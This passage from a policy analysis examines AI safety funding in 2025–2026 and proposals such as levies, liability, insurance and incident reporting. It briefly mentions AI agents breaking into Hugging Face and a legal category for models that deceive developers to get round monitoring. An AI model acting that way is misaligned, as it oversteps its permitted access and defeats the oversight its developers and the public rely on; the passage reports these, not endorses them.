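The UK government's October plan to spend about £600 million comes closer to funded prevention. The British plan and the American pact both followed the break-in, but timing alone doesn't show that either was a response to it. Governments had other reasons to act on AI in autumn 2026, including growing attacks on computer systems and an American election.

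It is also too early to conclude that the Hugging Face break-in won't lead to a law. The Take It Down Act and SB 243 came 19 and 20 months after the events that prompted them. At that pace, a law responding to the break-in would come in early 2028.

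## Where the money for AI safety goes

None of the AI laws compared above pays for safety research, so researchers outside the AI companies rely heavily on philanthropists. According to figures Manifund had collected by 1 November 2026, philanthropic funders gave about $566 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals exclude government spending and AI companies' spending on their own safety research.

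| Funder | 2025, $m | Expected in 2026, $m | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Public grants list; the funder's own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A staff member's post; a target since taken down |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | A plan to give "up to" this sum |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 | A job advert |
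| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | A forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | An estimate; private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | A published programme; an estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Grants to date, extended to the full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | 10 | A pledge of €50m over three to seven years |
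| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Grants to date, extended to the full year |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Public grants list; an estimate |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |

Longview advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. Macroscopic and Astralis are European nonprofits. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, funds GTR. Lightcone Commons is a platform where several donors fund projects together.

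### Why the totals are rough

Coefficient Giving's public grants list shows $324.3 million from its AI fund in 2025 and $85.0 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks, which add up to the $409 million. Coefficient Giving itself reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). Using that figure instead would lower the 2025 total to $508 million.

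The public list is also months behind. A commenter on Jacco's *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* thought it might be missing up to half of the funder's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. By mid-October 2026 the two funds had listed $287 million for the year, less than the $352 million Coefficient Giving says it committed in August alone.

A commitment can take years to reach the people doing the work. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Suppose it paid out every grant evenly over three years. The $168 million it committed in 2024, the $351 million in 2025 and the $1 billion expected in 2026 would then produce payments of about $506 million in 2026:

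($168m + $351m + $1,000m) / 3 ≈ $506m

So a near-tripling of commitments in one year doesn't mean that researchers have three times as much to spend.

Several of the other 2026 figures are mostly statements of intent. Manifund forecast $350 million from Longview Philanthropy in an earlier edition of its bulletin, but lowered this to $200 million in the November edition. The $150 million difference is nearly as much as the $157 million that all funders except Coefficient Giving gave in total in 2025. Even Longview's past giving is uncertain. It reported directing over $50 million in 2025, but a staff member later put the amount at over $60 million, and a job advert gave a figure of over $75 million, which covers all its causes. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign that the money had materialised.

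The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the least certain of the large entries. The foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it hadn't published the recipients. That programme covers biological and cyber threats and AI's effects on young people, as well as the safety of models. The totals also include some biosecurity money through BlueDot, which funds both biosecurity and AI safety. Biosecurity shouldn't inflate Coefficient Giving's $1 billion much, since the funder counts those grants separately and had made more than $150 million of them in 2026 by September.

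Some money appears in the table twice because funders give to one another. For example, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, and Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot. Even if all the money from BlueDot, Manifund, Lightcone Commons and the Transformative AI Fund were counted twice, removing the duplicates would lower the 2026 total by $68 million, or less than 4%. Manifund also leaves out some funders, such as the Future of Life Institute, which made $7.08 million in grants in 2025.

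Other databases offer only a limited check. *Announcing Trace* reports that Manifund's own Trace database tracked $2.8 billion of safety funding since 2003 when it launched in August 2026. By November the total was $3.5 billion, though some of the rise probably comes from older grants that Manifund had only just found. Manifund warns that an AI system assigned most of the cause labels and that some totals are guesses. Trace's figure for the Tactical Opportunities Fund's giving in 2026 is $25 million, while the bulletin's forecast is $40 million.

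These errors are too small to explain the growth. Coefficient Giving reports that its commitments doubled in 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published recommendations nearly doubled in 2026. The 2025 total is probably right to within about $100 million, excluding grants that funders keep private. The 2026 total could be wrong by several hundred million dollars.

### How much depends on one funder

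Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the 2025 total, or 69% if its own figure is right. Its expected share for 2026 is 54%, but most of this apparent shift towards a wider range of funders depends on two uncertain entries. If the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2026 and Longview only repeated its $60 million, Coefficient Giving's share would be 68%.

There are also fewer independent donors than funders. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he offered about $5 million for Lightcone Commons' first round. In 2025, though, Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than the couple's foundation, about a fifth of its giving to all causes, according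 to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. If those donors also paid for a fifth of its AI grants, the couple supplied about 58% of all philanthropic money for AI safety that year.

A grantee can have several funders and still depend on one. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced commitments to a safety research group from what it called a diverse set of organisations, and said this would help the group withstand changes in funding. A copy of a grant record on Longterm Wiki (2026) lists $28.7 million over three years from Coefficient Giving. If the copy is accurate and the announcement includes that grant, Coefficient Giving could account for up to 95% of the money.

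One clear advantage of this concentration is speed, which a committee of ten foundations would struggle to match. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, the funder approved $10 million to help him set up an institute.

The disadvantage is that a mistake or a change of mind by one funder affects the whole field. If Coefficient Giving had given a quarter less in 2025, the other funders in the table would have had to give 65% more in total to make up the difference. If Coefficient Giving's staff find a researcher's approach unconvincing, the researcher has few other places to ask for several million dollars. Smaller funders might rightly disagree, but their combined budgets in 2025 were too small to test many expensive ideas.

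In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Stan's example is Redwood Research, which is partly funded by grants from Coefficient Giving and helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The warning applies more to future funding than to current funding. Forbes India's *Change agents* put the couple's stake in Anthropic at about $500 million, compared with roughly $21 billion in Moskovitz's personal fortune and their foundation. They had moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A collapse in Anthropic's value would have cost them little, although Moskovitz made his first fortune at Facebook, whose parent company Meta also develops AI.

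Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if OpenAI and Anthropic go public. If 5% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year, more than its total for 2026. Much of that money would come from people whose wealth depends on the companies that the research is meant to check. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions on safety and governance within several years but have too few advisers to find projects.

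Anthropic's own gift may go to causes other than AI safety. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, a stake that would be worth $100 billion if the company were worth $2 trillion. Anthropic says that its safety research will continue inside the company and that the fund is for other kinds of giving, perhaps including help with AI's effects on jobs.

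### Small donors

Ordinary donors provide a tiny share of the money. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which anyone could give to, received $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025:

$1,500,000 / 2,171 ≈ $690 each

That is about 0.3% of the year's philanthropic total. It would take around 230,000 donors giving $690 each to fund Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. The typical donor may have given less than the average, since a few large gifts could account for much of the money.

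People can also give to AI safety through other funds or directly to research groups. If every dollar that Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund's predecessor gave out in 2025 had also come from small donors, the three funds together would have supplied about $8.7 million, or 1.5% of the total. The real share is probably lower because larger donors use those funds too, but nobody has counted the gifts people make directly to research groups.

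These figures are weak evidence of what the public wants. Free-riding would keep the number of donors low, but so would the fact that few people have heard of these funds. Longview is now closing the Emerging Challenges Fund, and its private funds are for people giving more than $100,000.

### What governments spend

Britain has made the largest clearly labelled public commitment among the governments considered here. The June 2025 Spending Review gave the UK AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before their release, £240 million (Civil Service World, *Spending Review*). The October 2026 Budget added £120 million (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The total is £360 million, or about $470 million at $1.30 to the pound. The institute will presumably spend that over several years, while Coefficient Giving expects to commit more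 than twice as much in 2026 alone.

techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) counts at least £415 million for AI security in the Budget. Only £120 million of that (29%) is for the institute, while £165 million is for biosecurity and £130 million is for two programmes on cyber defence and software vulnerabilities. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents where AI agents go rogue. These programmes could all reduce harm from AI, but very little of the money is for research on making AI systems themselves safe.

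The Alignment Project funds that research, but about a fifth of its money comes from OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute also lists the Canadian and Australian governments, Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund as backers. Adding the whole project to the philanthropic total would therefore count some gifts twice. According to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025), the support at its launch also included £5 million of credits for Amazon's cloud computing service, which researchers can't use to pay salaries.

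In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which funds university research on understanding and controlling AI systems. The current round offers one-year awards of about $1.5 million, so a hundred of them would total less than Resolution's grant. AI Forge works with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute.

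CAISI mostly does testing and standards work, and the European Union's AI Office mostly enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Both spend more on officials and contractors than on outside researchers, so comparing their budgets with a grant fund's would reveal little about research. This spending still counts as preventive, so a full public total would have to include the salaries of the people who check whether companies follow the rules. Governments don't usually separate those salaries from a ministry's other costs.

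### What companies disclose

The companies that build advanced AI probably employ many of the world's safety researchers, but they disclose little about how much they spend on safety research. Anthropic said its safety research would stay inside the company but gave no spending figure. OpenAI made one of the few measurable promises in July 2023, when it pledged a fifth of its computing power over four years to a team working on how to control very capable AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later.

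Even a modest safety programme inside a company could rival philanthropic funding. A company with 200 safety researchers, each costing $1 million a year in pay and computing (both figures are invented), would spend $200 million a year, more than any funder except Coefficient Giving gave in 2025. But some safety work also helps to sell products, so outsiders would need to know how a company defined safety before comparing its spending with a foundation's.

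Companies disclose more about their donations. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with several philanthropic partners. The Frontier Model Forum puts the fund at over $10 million but doesn't separate the companies' money from the philanthropic partners'. By comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $9.4 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, according to figures reported by Digi.no and Infobae. Manifund found no new grants from the AI Safety Fund in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down.

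Much of the newer corporate support comes as computing power and access to models rather than cash. Nvidia has promised computing power that it values at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic are providing up to £200 million in credits and model access for Britain's biosecurity programme. These gifts can be very useful to researchers, who need computing power. But the companies set the prices, and an hour on an otherwise idle chip costs its owner far less than a customer would pay.

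### Do donors give more to identifiable harms?

If donors favour identifiable victims, we would expect foundations to give more to work on AI's present harms than to work on catastrophes that may never happen. The largest coalition working on present harms is Humanity AI, in which ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, promised $500 million over five years. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists the coalition's subjects as democracy, education, culture, work and security. Members make their own grants in these areas and contribute to a shared pool.

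The $500 million promise averages $100 million a year, so comparing the full sum with one year of safety giving would be misleading. The pool has also paid out little so far. It awarded $8 million to 12 organisations in spring 2026 and set aside $10 million for an open call, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Applications closed on 21 October, according to the timetable in Humanity AI (2026), so the $10 million was probably still unspent at the start of November.

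A fair comparison sets plans against plans and awarded grants against awarded grants.

| What counts as giving for present harms | Amount | Giving for AI safety | Safety dollars per dollar for present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Humanity AI grants already awarded | $8m | $287m (Coefficient Giving's public list for 2026) | 36 |
| Humanity AI's whole promise, averaged per year | $100m | $1,852m (all funders' plans for 2026) | 19 |
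| The same, plus Anthropic's money for jobs and the OpenAI Foundation's community grants | $350m | $1,852m | 5 |
| All of that, plus beneficial uses of AI | $2,050m | $1,852m | 0.9 |

The awarded grants are the narrowest comparison because they exclude separate giving by Humanity AI's members and all giving by safety funders other than Coefficient Giving. Of the $350 million, Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on work, as Olson reports, and the OpenAI Foundation promised $50 million for 2026 in its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. That fund's first large round gave unrestricted grants to 208 community organisations, so some of the money may have little to do with harm from AI.

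Present harms receive more money only if the category includes projects that use AI to do good. The Gates Foundation committed $1 billion to AI for health, education and farming, according to Boston 25 News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $1 billion over a year for health research and for AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The table counts $700 million of that pledge as funding for present harms, after subtracting the $250 million expected for AI resilience and the $50 million for community groups. It also treats Gates's and Anthropic's commitments as if the funders would spend them in one year, which makes giving for present harms look larger than it probably is.

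Donors who have made money from technology seem to like funding research that uses AI. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan paying for disease research that uses AI, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, donating computing power to scientists. A vaccine found with AI helps people whose illness AI didn't cause, so such projects don't belong in a comparison of AI harms. But AI safety may compete with them for donors' money more than it competes with help for people whom AI has harmed.

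So foundations appear to give several times more to AI safety than to work on present AI harms. Much of the gap comes from Coefficient Giving. The other safety funders gave $157 million in 2025, about one and a half times Humanity AI's yearly average. They expect to give $852 million in 2026, but that includes the uncertain plans of the OpenAI Foundation and Longview. Counting donors instead of dollars might also change the comparison, because ten well-known American foundations joined Humanity AI, while a single couple supplied more than half of the money for AI safety.

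The table also understates giving for present harms by an unknown amount. Foundations outside the coalition work on subjects such as privacy and discrimination, and many of their grants don't mention AI. A legal charity that helps tenants an algorithm has wrongly rejected may describe its work as housing. But these missing grants would have to total many times Humanity AI's yearly average to close the gap with $1.85 billion.

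Even the money for present harms rarely goes to identified victims. Humanity AI's first grants paid for policy research, journalism, civil rights advocacy and public discussions in libraries. The grant closest to direct help was $500,000 for the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice, whose work includes "accountability and repair" for harms from digital technology and AI. Most people who benefit will be statistical victims, such as workers whom a better rule protects from unfair dismissal. A family like the Habibs would normally sue for compensation, and a foundation would have little reason to pay damages on a company's behalf.

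Some funders support both kinds of work. The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI, helped pay for the companies' AI Safety Fund, and gave $450,000 in 2025 and 2026 to meetings of scientists on the risks of advanced AI. Its grants database lists this money under *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. A foundation worried about chatbots and children might reasonably fund the same tests as one worried about loss of control.

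Outside AI, Tuna and Moskovitz have given most to global health, including work on malaria and clean water. Nobody can say which child a particular bed net will save, so their giving shows they are willing to help statistical victims on a large scale, whether the deaths are certain, as with malaria, or may never happen, as with AI.

None of this shows that the public gives in the same way as large foundations. To test the premise for ordinary donors, researchers would need to compare how much people give to families harmed by AI, for example through crowdfunding, with how much they give to funds like Longview's.

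### Safety giving compared with AI investment

Campaigners often compare safety funding with the money going into AI. Tuna told Forbes India that hundreds of billions of dollars were going into making AI more capable. If investors and companies had spent $500 billion in 2025, a round number chosen for illustration, they would have spent about $880 for every dollar philanthropists gave to safety. If they spent the same in 2026 and funders kept to their plans, the figure would fall to about $270.

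Ratios like these show how small philanthropy is compared with the industry. They also suggest that companies could multiply the field's budget with little effect on their own, since 1% of $500 billion is $5 billion. But the ratios exclude companies' internal safety work, and including it could change them greatly. Most AI investment goes to chips, buildings and electricity, while the largest cost of safety research may be salaries, so the number of useful safety projects doesn't automatically double when a company doubles its data centres.

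There is also no correct ratio of safety spending to data-centre spending, because data-centre spending enters the Samuelson condition only through its effect on the risk. The corrected version of Jones's short formula gives a more relevant benchmark of about $56 billion a year for the United States. Funders' plans for 2026 amount to about 3% of that. Even if donors gave all of Berger's projected $40 billion a year to AI safety, they would fall short of the benchmark. But if spending were only a thirtieth as effective as Jones guessed, the benchmark would be roughly what philanthropists already plan to give.

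## Proposals for compulsory and public funding

Governments can raise far more for prevention than philanthropists can, because they can make people pay. Compulsory payment stops free-riding and doesn't depend on sympathy for a victim. Legislators still have to pass a law, and someone has to check that the money buys prevention.

| Measure | Who pays | How the sum is set | Who spends the money | Status in early December 2026 |
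|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research share | Developers and public funders | At least a third of AI research budgets | The same organisations | Proposal |
| Levy | Large frontier developers | The regulator's costs, divided among them | The regulator | Law in New York, in force from January 2027 |
| Protected public budget | Taxpayers or levy payers | Fixed for several years, or outside the general budget | A public agency | In use in Britain and New York; proposed for US federal examiners |
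| Liability and insurance | Developers | Courts and insurers | Developers, on their own safeguards | Ordinary liability exists; the stronger versions are proposals |
| Incident reporting | Developers | The cost of finding and reporting incidents | Developers and the regulator | Law in California; New York and Illinois follow in January 2027 |

### A third of research budgets

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues call on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. Each company would spend the money itself. Governments could add prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if somebody develops it.

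If large developers spent $60 billion a year on research and development (an invented figure), a third would be $20 billion, more than ten times what philanthropists planned to give in 2026. A field that already struggles to find founders and grant-makers couldn't quickly put that much money to good use. A fixed share also has little to do with the Samuelson condition, under which the right amount depends on how much harm the next dollar prevents. The main advantages of a fixed share are that it is easy to understand and that safety spending grows with the industry.

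The hardest part is deciding what counts as safety research. The list drawn up by Bengio and colleagues includes overseeing AI systems, making them honest and robust, understanding how they work internally, reducing bias and testing for dangerous capabilities. Companies already do much of this to improve their products. Suppose a developer spends $300 million of its $9 billion research budget on safety. It could reach a third by relabelling $2.7 billion of existing work, such as making a chatbot follow instructions more reliably, without starting any new projects. A narrow definition would prevent that, but would also exclude useful work that also pleases customers, such as a monitor that stops an agent from deleting files.

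A share of money may also be the wrong measure of a company's support for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites an Epoch AI analysis finding that computing power accounts for most of AI companies' expenses. A safety team could therefore have plenty of staff and still lack the computing power for its experiments. OpenAI addressed this in 2023 by pledging computing power for safety, but it abandoned the pledge, which no outsider could enforce.

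*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would require developers to file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their research. The reports would cover four categories, one of which is safety, evaluation and oversight, and would rely on figures an auditor can check, such as shares of computing power. The plan doesn't set a minimum share for safety, but a regulator with these records could check compliance with one by examining a sample of projects.

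### Levies on developers

A levy makes relabelling harder because the developer pays the money to someone else. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) created one by amending the RAISE Act to make large frontier developers share the cost of the state office that administers the law. Large frontier developers are companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Governor Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

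The sums are small. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state budget sets aside $10.4 million for the computer systems and staff needed to carry out the act. If the levy covered the full amount and five developers paid equal shares, each would owe about $2.1 million, or 0.4% of revenue for the smallest company that qualifies. The bill describes the shares as "pro rata" but doesn't specify whether they depend on revenue, computing power or something else.

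The New York Department of Financial Services, which houses the new AI office, already funds itself entirely through fees it charges the more than 3,000 banks, insurers and other financial institutions it supervises.

The AI levy pays for oversight, not research, and its total of $10.4 million is about a fifteenth of Resolution's grant. But New York has used levies for research too. New York State Assembly's *NY A08808*, a budget bill from the 2023–24 session, let the state's energy research authority charge gas and electric companies for part of its research and return any unused money to them. The 2026 executive budget contains a similar charge, according to a New York State Assembly memo. An AI research levy could send the money to an independent fund with its own reviewers. A 1% levy on the hypothetical $60 billion would raise $600 million a year, slightly more than philanthropists gave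 to AI safety in 2025.

Legislators could also charge developers according to the danger they create. A climate bill from the New York State Legislature would charge fossil fuel companies a total of $75 billion, divided according to their past emissions, without requiring proof of wrongdoing. Emissions are a reasonable measure of a company's contribution to climate change. The nearest equivalent for AI is the computing power used in training, but ARI warns that this is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing.

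Safety researchers would have to compete for the proceeds of a tax on AI. The chief executive of the French developer Mistral wants a levy on AI companies' revenue in Europe to pay for culture and new creative work, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* favours paying the proceeds to the public. A forum proposal called *Data Taxation* would tax the data used to train models and divide the money between redistribution and causes such as safety research. Payments to households have a political advantage if voters reward relief payments but not spending on disaster prevention, as Healy and Malhotra found.

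A regulator or examiner that depends on a few companies for income may also be reluctant to upset them. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator could still worry about losing next year's contract. ARI would pass examination fees through a fund run by the regulator, limit the share of an examiner's revenue that comes from one developer, and rotate examiners between companies.

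### Budgets that outlast the news

Public interest in flood protection faded within two years of Hurricane Katrina, and a safety agency that needs a new vote on its budget every year could lose funding if interest in AI safety faded similarly. Budget cuts can weaken a law without anyone repealing it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, makes this point about a proposed federal framework under which CAISI, the government's testing centre, would evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so understaffing CAISI would weaken the requirement.

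Suppose CAISI can evaluate 12 models a year and developers release 16. Four are released without a completed evaluation. If Congress cuts CAISI's budget by a quarter and it can evaluate only nine, seven are released without one, even though the law hasn't changed.

A government can protect funding by setting budgets for several years at once, as Britain's Spending Review did for the UK AI Security Institute. It can also pay for an agency through a levy, so that the agency doesn't compete with schools and hospitals for tax money. New York funds its AI office this way, though the office's costs still appear in the state budget, so lawmakers may keep some control over them. A government could also endow a research body. At a return of 4% a year after inflation, $2.5 billion would provide $100 million a year indefinitely. That is a lot of money to find at once, and a later government might still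 take it back.

ARI wants dedicated funding for federal examiners and special powers to hire them, since government salaries compete poorly with those at AI companies. It would also require the government to keep conducting some examinations itself, even if private firms did most of them. Otherwise officials might lose the expertise needed to judge the private examiners' work.

Protection from cuts can keep a useless programme alive, and the results of preventive work are hard to check. ARI therefore proposes ending the whole scheme after nine years unless Congress renews it, with independent reviews before then. The deadline gives legislators a reason to look at the evidence, but prevention could also lapse in a quiet year because Congress failed to act.

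### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to spend their own money on preventing it. No official has to decide how much they should spend. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and its developer would have to pay for all of it. An insurer that took on the risk would need to charge at least the expected loss:

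0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million a year

The actual premium would be higher than $10 million a year, because at that rate the insurer would need 1,000 years of premiums to cover one claim and would have to hold a large reserve. But if the developer could prove it had halved the odds of a claim, the minimum premium would fall to $5 million. Any safeguard that achieved this for less than $5 million a year would pay for itself.

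Compulsory insurance stops a developer from going uninsured and planning to declare bankruptcy if its AI causes a disaster. Most US states require drivers to carry liability insurance for the same reason. But motor insurers can set prices using records of millions of accidents, and nobody has comparable records for AI. If an insurer can't tell careful developers from careless ones, it will charge both the same, so being careful won't lower a developer's premium.

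A deeper problem arises when the damage exceeds what anyone could pay. Suppose a disaster with the same 0.1% chance would cost $1 trillion, and the developer and its insurer could together pay at most $50 billion.

| | $10 billion disaster | $1 trillion disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Expected payment by developer and insurer | $10 million | $50 million |
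| Value to the public of halving the risk | $5 million | $500 million |
| Saving to the developer from halving the risk | $5 million | $25 million |

A safeguard that halved the larger risk for $100 million a year would be a bargain for the public, but the developer would lose $75 million a year by adopting it. Liability would provide no incentive to prevent a disaster that killed everyone.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that courts award punitive damages when an AI system causes a harm small enough for its developer to pay for. These damages would go beyond the victim's own loss to reflect the catastrophe that the same conduct might have caused.

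The logic is easiest to see with numbers, which are invented here. Suppose the model in the trillion-dollar example also has a 10% chance each year of a smaller accident that does $100 million of damage, and that both dangers come from the same weakness. The developer could never pay $950 billion of the larger loss, so the expected damage that liability misses is:

0.001 × $950 billion = $950 million a year

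To charge for this through the smaller accident, a court would divide by the chance that the accident happens:

$950 million / 0.1 = $9.5 billion

After an accident, the developer would pay $100 million in compensation and $9.5 billion in punitive damages. Its expected payments would rise to about $1.01 billion a year, equal to the expected damage from both risks. Halving both risks would then save it about $505 million a year, so it would buy the $100 million safeguard.

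The scheme depends on frequent warnings. If the smaller accident had only a 1% chance of happening each year, the punitive damages would have to be $95 billion, which the developer couldn't pay either. A catastrophe without warning would never come before a court.

Developers might also prevent the smaller accidents that serve as warnings and leave the catastrophe as likely as before. In the example, halving only the chance of the smaller accident would save the developer $480 million a year, while halving only the chance of catastrophe would save it $25 million. Weil concedes that liability could have this effect. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. This condition is right in principle, but a jury would have to estimate how closely the two risks are connected even though the catastrophe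 has never happened.

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's own summary, identifies two obstacles in current US law: victims must prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages. Weil would apply strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities for which the law already imposes strict liability. He also wants compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to an announcement of his February 2026 talk (Harvard College, 2026).

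Bengio and colleagues ask for less. They would hold developers responsible for harms that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would instead protect developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models if the developers chose to be certified by private bodies that the government oversees. This might persuade companies to accept inspections they would otherwise resist, but it removes a reason to go beyond what the certificate requires. In its plan, ARI rejects giving developers any immunity in exchange for compliance.

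Weil's proposals have not become law. The RAISE Act preserves existing rights to sue but gives victims no new one for violations of the act, and it doesn't require insurance. Some scholars think liability should only fill gaps until regulators take over. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the central problem. This argument is persuasive for harms that companies can afford to pay for, but the $1 trillion example suggests that, for the largest risks, a regulator would have to act before anyone was hurt.

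### Making near misses visible

Incident reporting raises little money, but it could help the people who set budgets judge whether the danger is growing and whether safeguards work. A decade without a catastrophe provides almost no evidence on either question, as an earlier example showed. Near misses are more informative because there are more of them. If developers reported 40 near misses one year and 20 the next, after adopting a new kind of monitor, the drop would be hard to attribute to chance, which typically moves a count of 40 by about six.

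California already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York will require reports within 72 hours starting in January 2027, and Illinois will combine similar rules with independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard.

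New York's RAISE Act leaves many near misses out of its definition of a critical safety incident. It lists four types of incident, and three require actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This type excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it.

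The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might not have qualified. No one was reported killed or injured, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents leading AI companies had recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in to New York only if the agents' conduct met the deception test. The state office can write further reporting rules, so it could require reports of more incidents without a new law.

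From 2028 the office must send a yearly summary of incidents to the governor, the leaders of both parties in the legislature and senior members of two technology committees. The governor and the leaders negotiate the state budget, so the summary will reach people who can act on it. But they will see only anonymous totals, and the individual reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. This secrecy may make companies more candid, but it also keeps voters from learning what the office has helped to prevent.

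States could at least share frontier AI safety reports with one another. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests using a secure platform that financial regulators already have.

A developer that improves its monitoring may find and report more incidents, and so appear more dangerous than a rival that doesn't look for them. The fine for a first violation in New York is also small, at most $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company in the large-developer category. A company that feared a scandal might hide an incident and risk the fine, unless an employee was likely to report it. ARI would therefore protect whistleblowers and let a single report from one of them trigger an examination.

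### Proposals before Congress

Congress had passed none of these measures by early December 2026. The voluntary White House pact from September does provide for internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

A House bill introduced in June would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). In September, senators were discussing a duty of care under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to a Senate aide and a lobbyist cited in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Anthropic's draft proposal would require incident reports and outside evaluations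 but override some state laws on the same subjects.

The Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone voted. State results also suggest that modest bills are more likely to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest had stalled, while those closer to what companies already do had become law.

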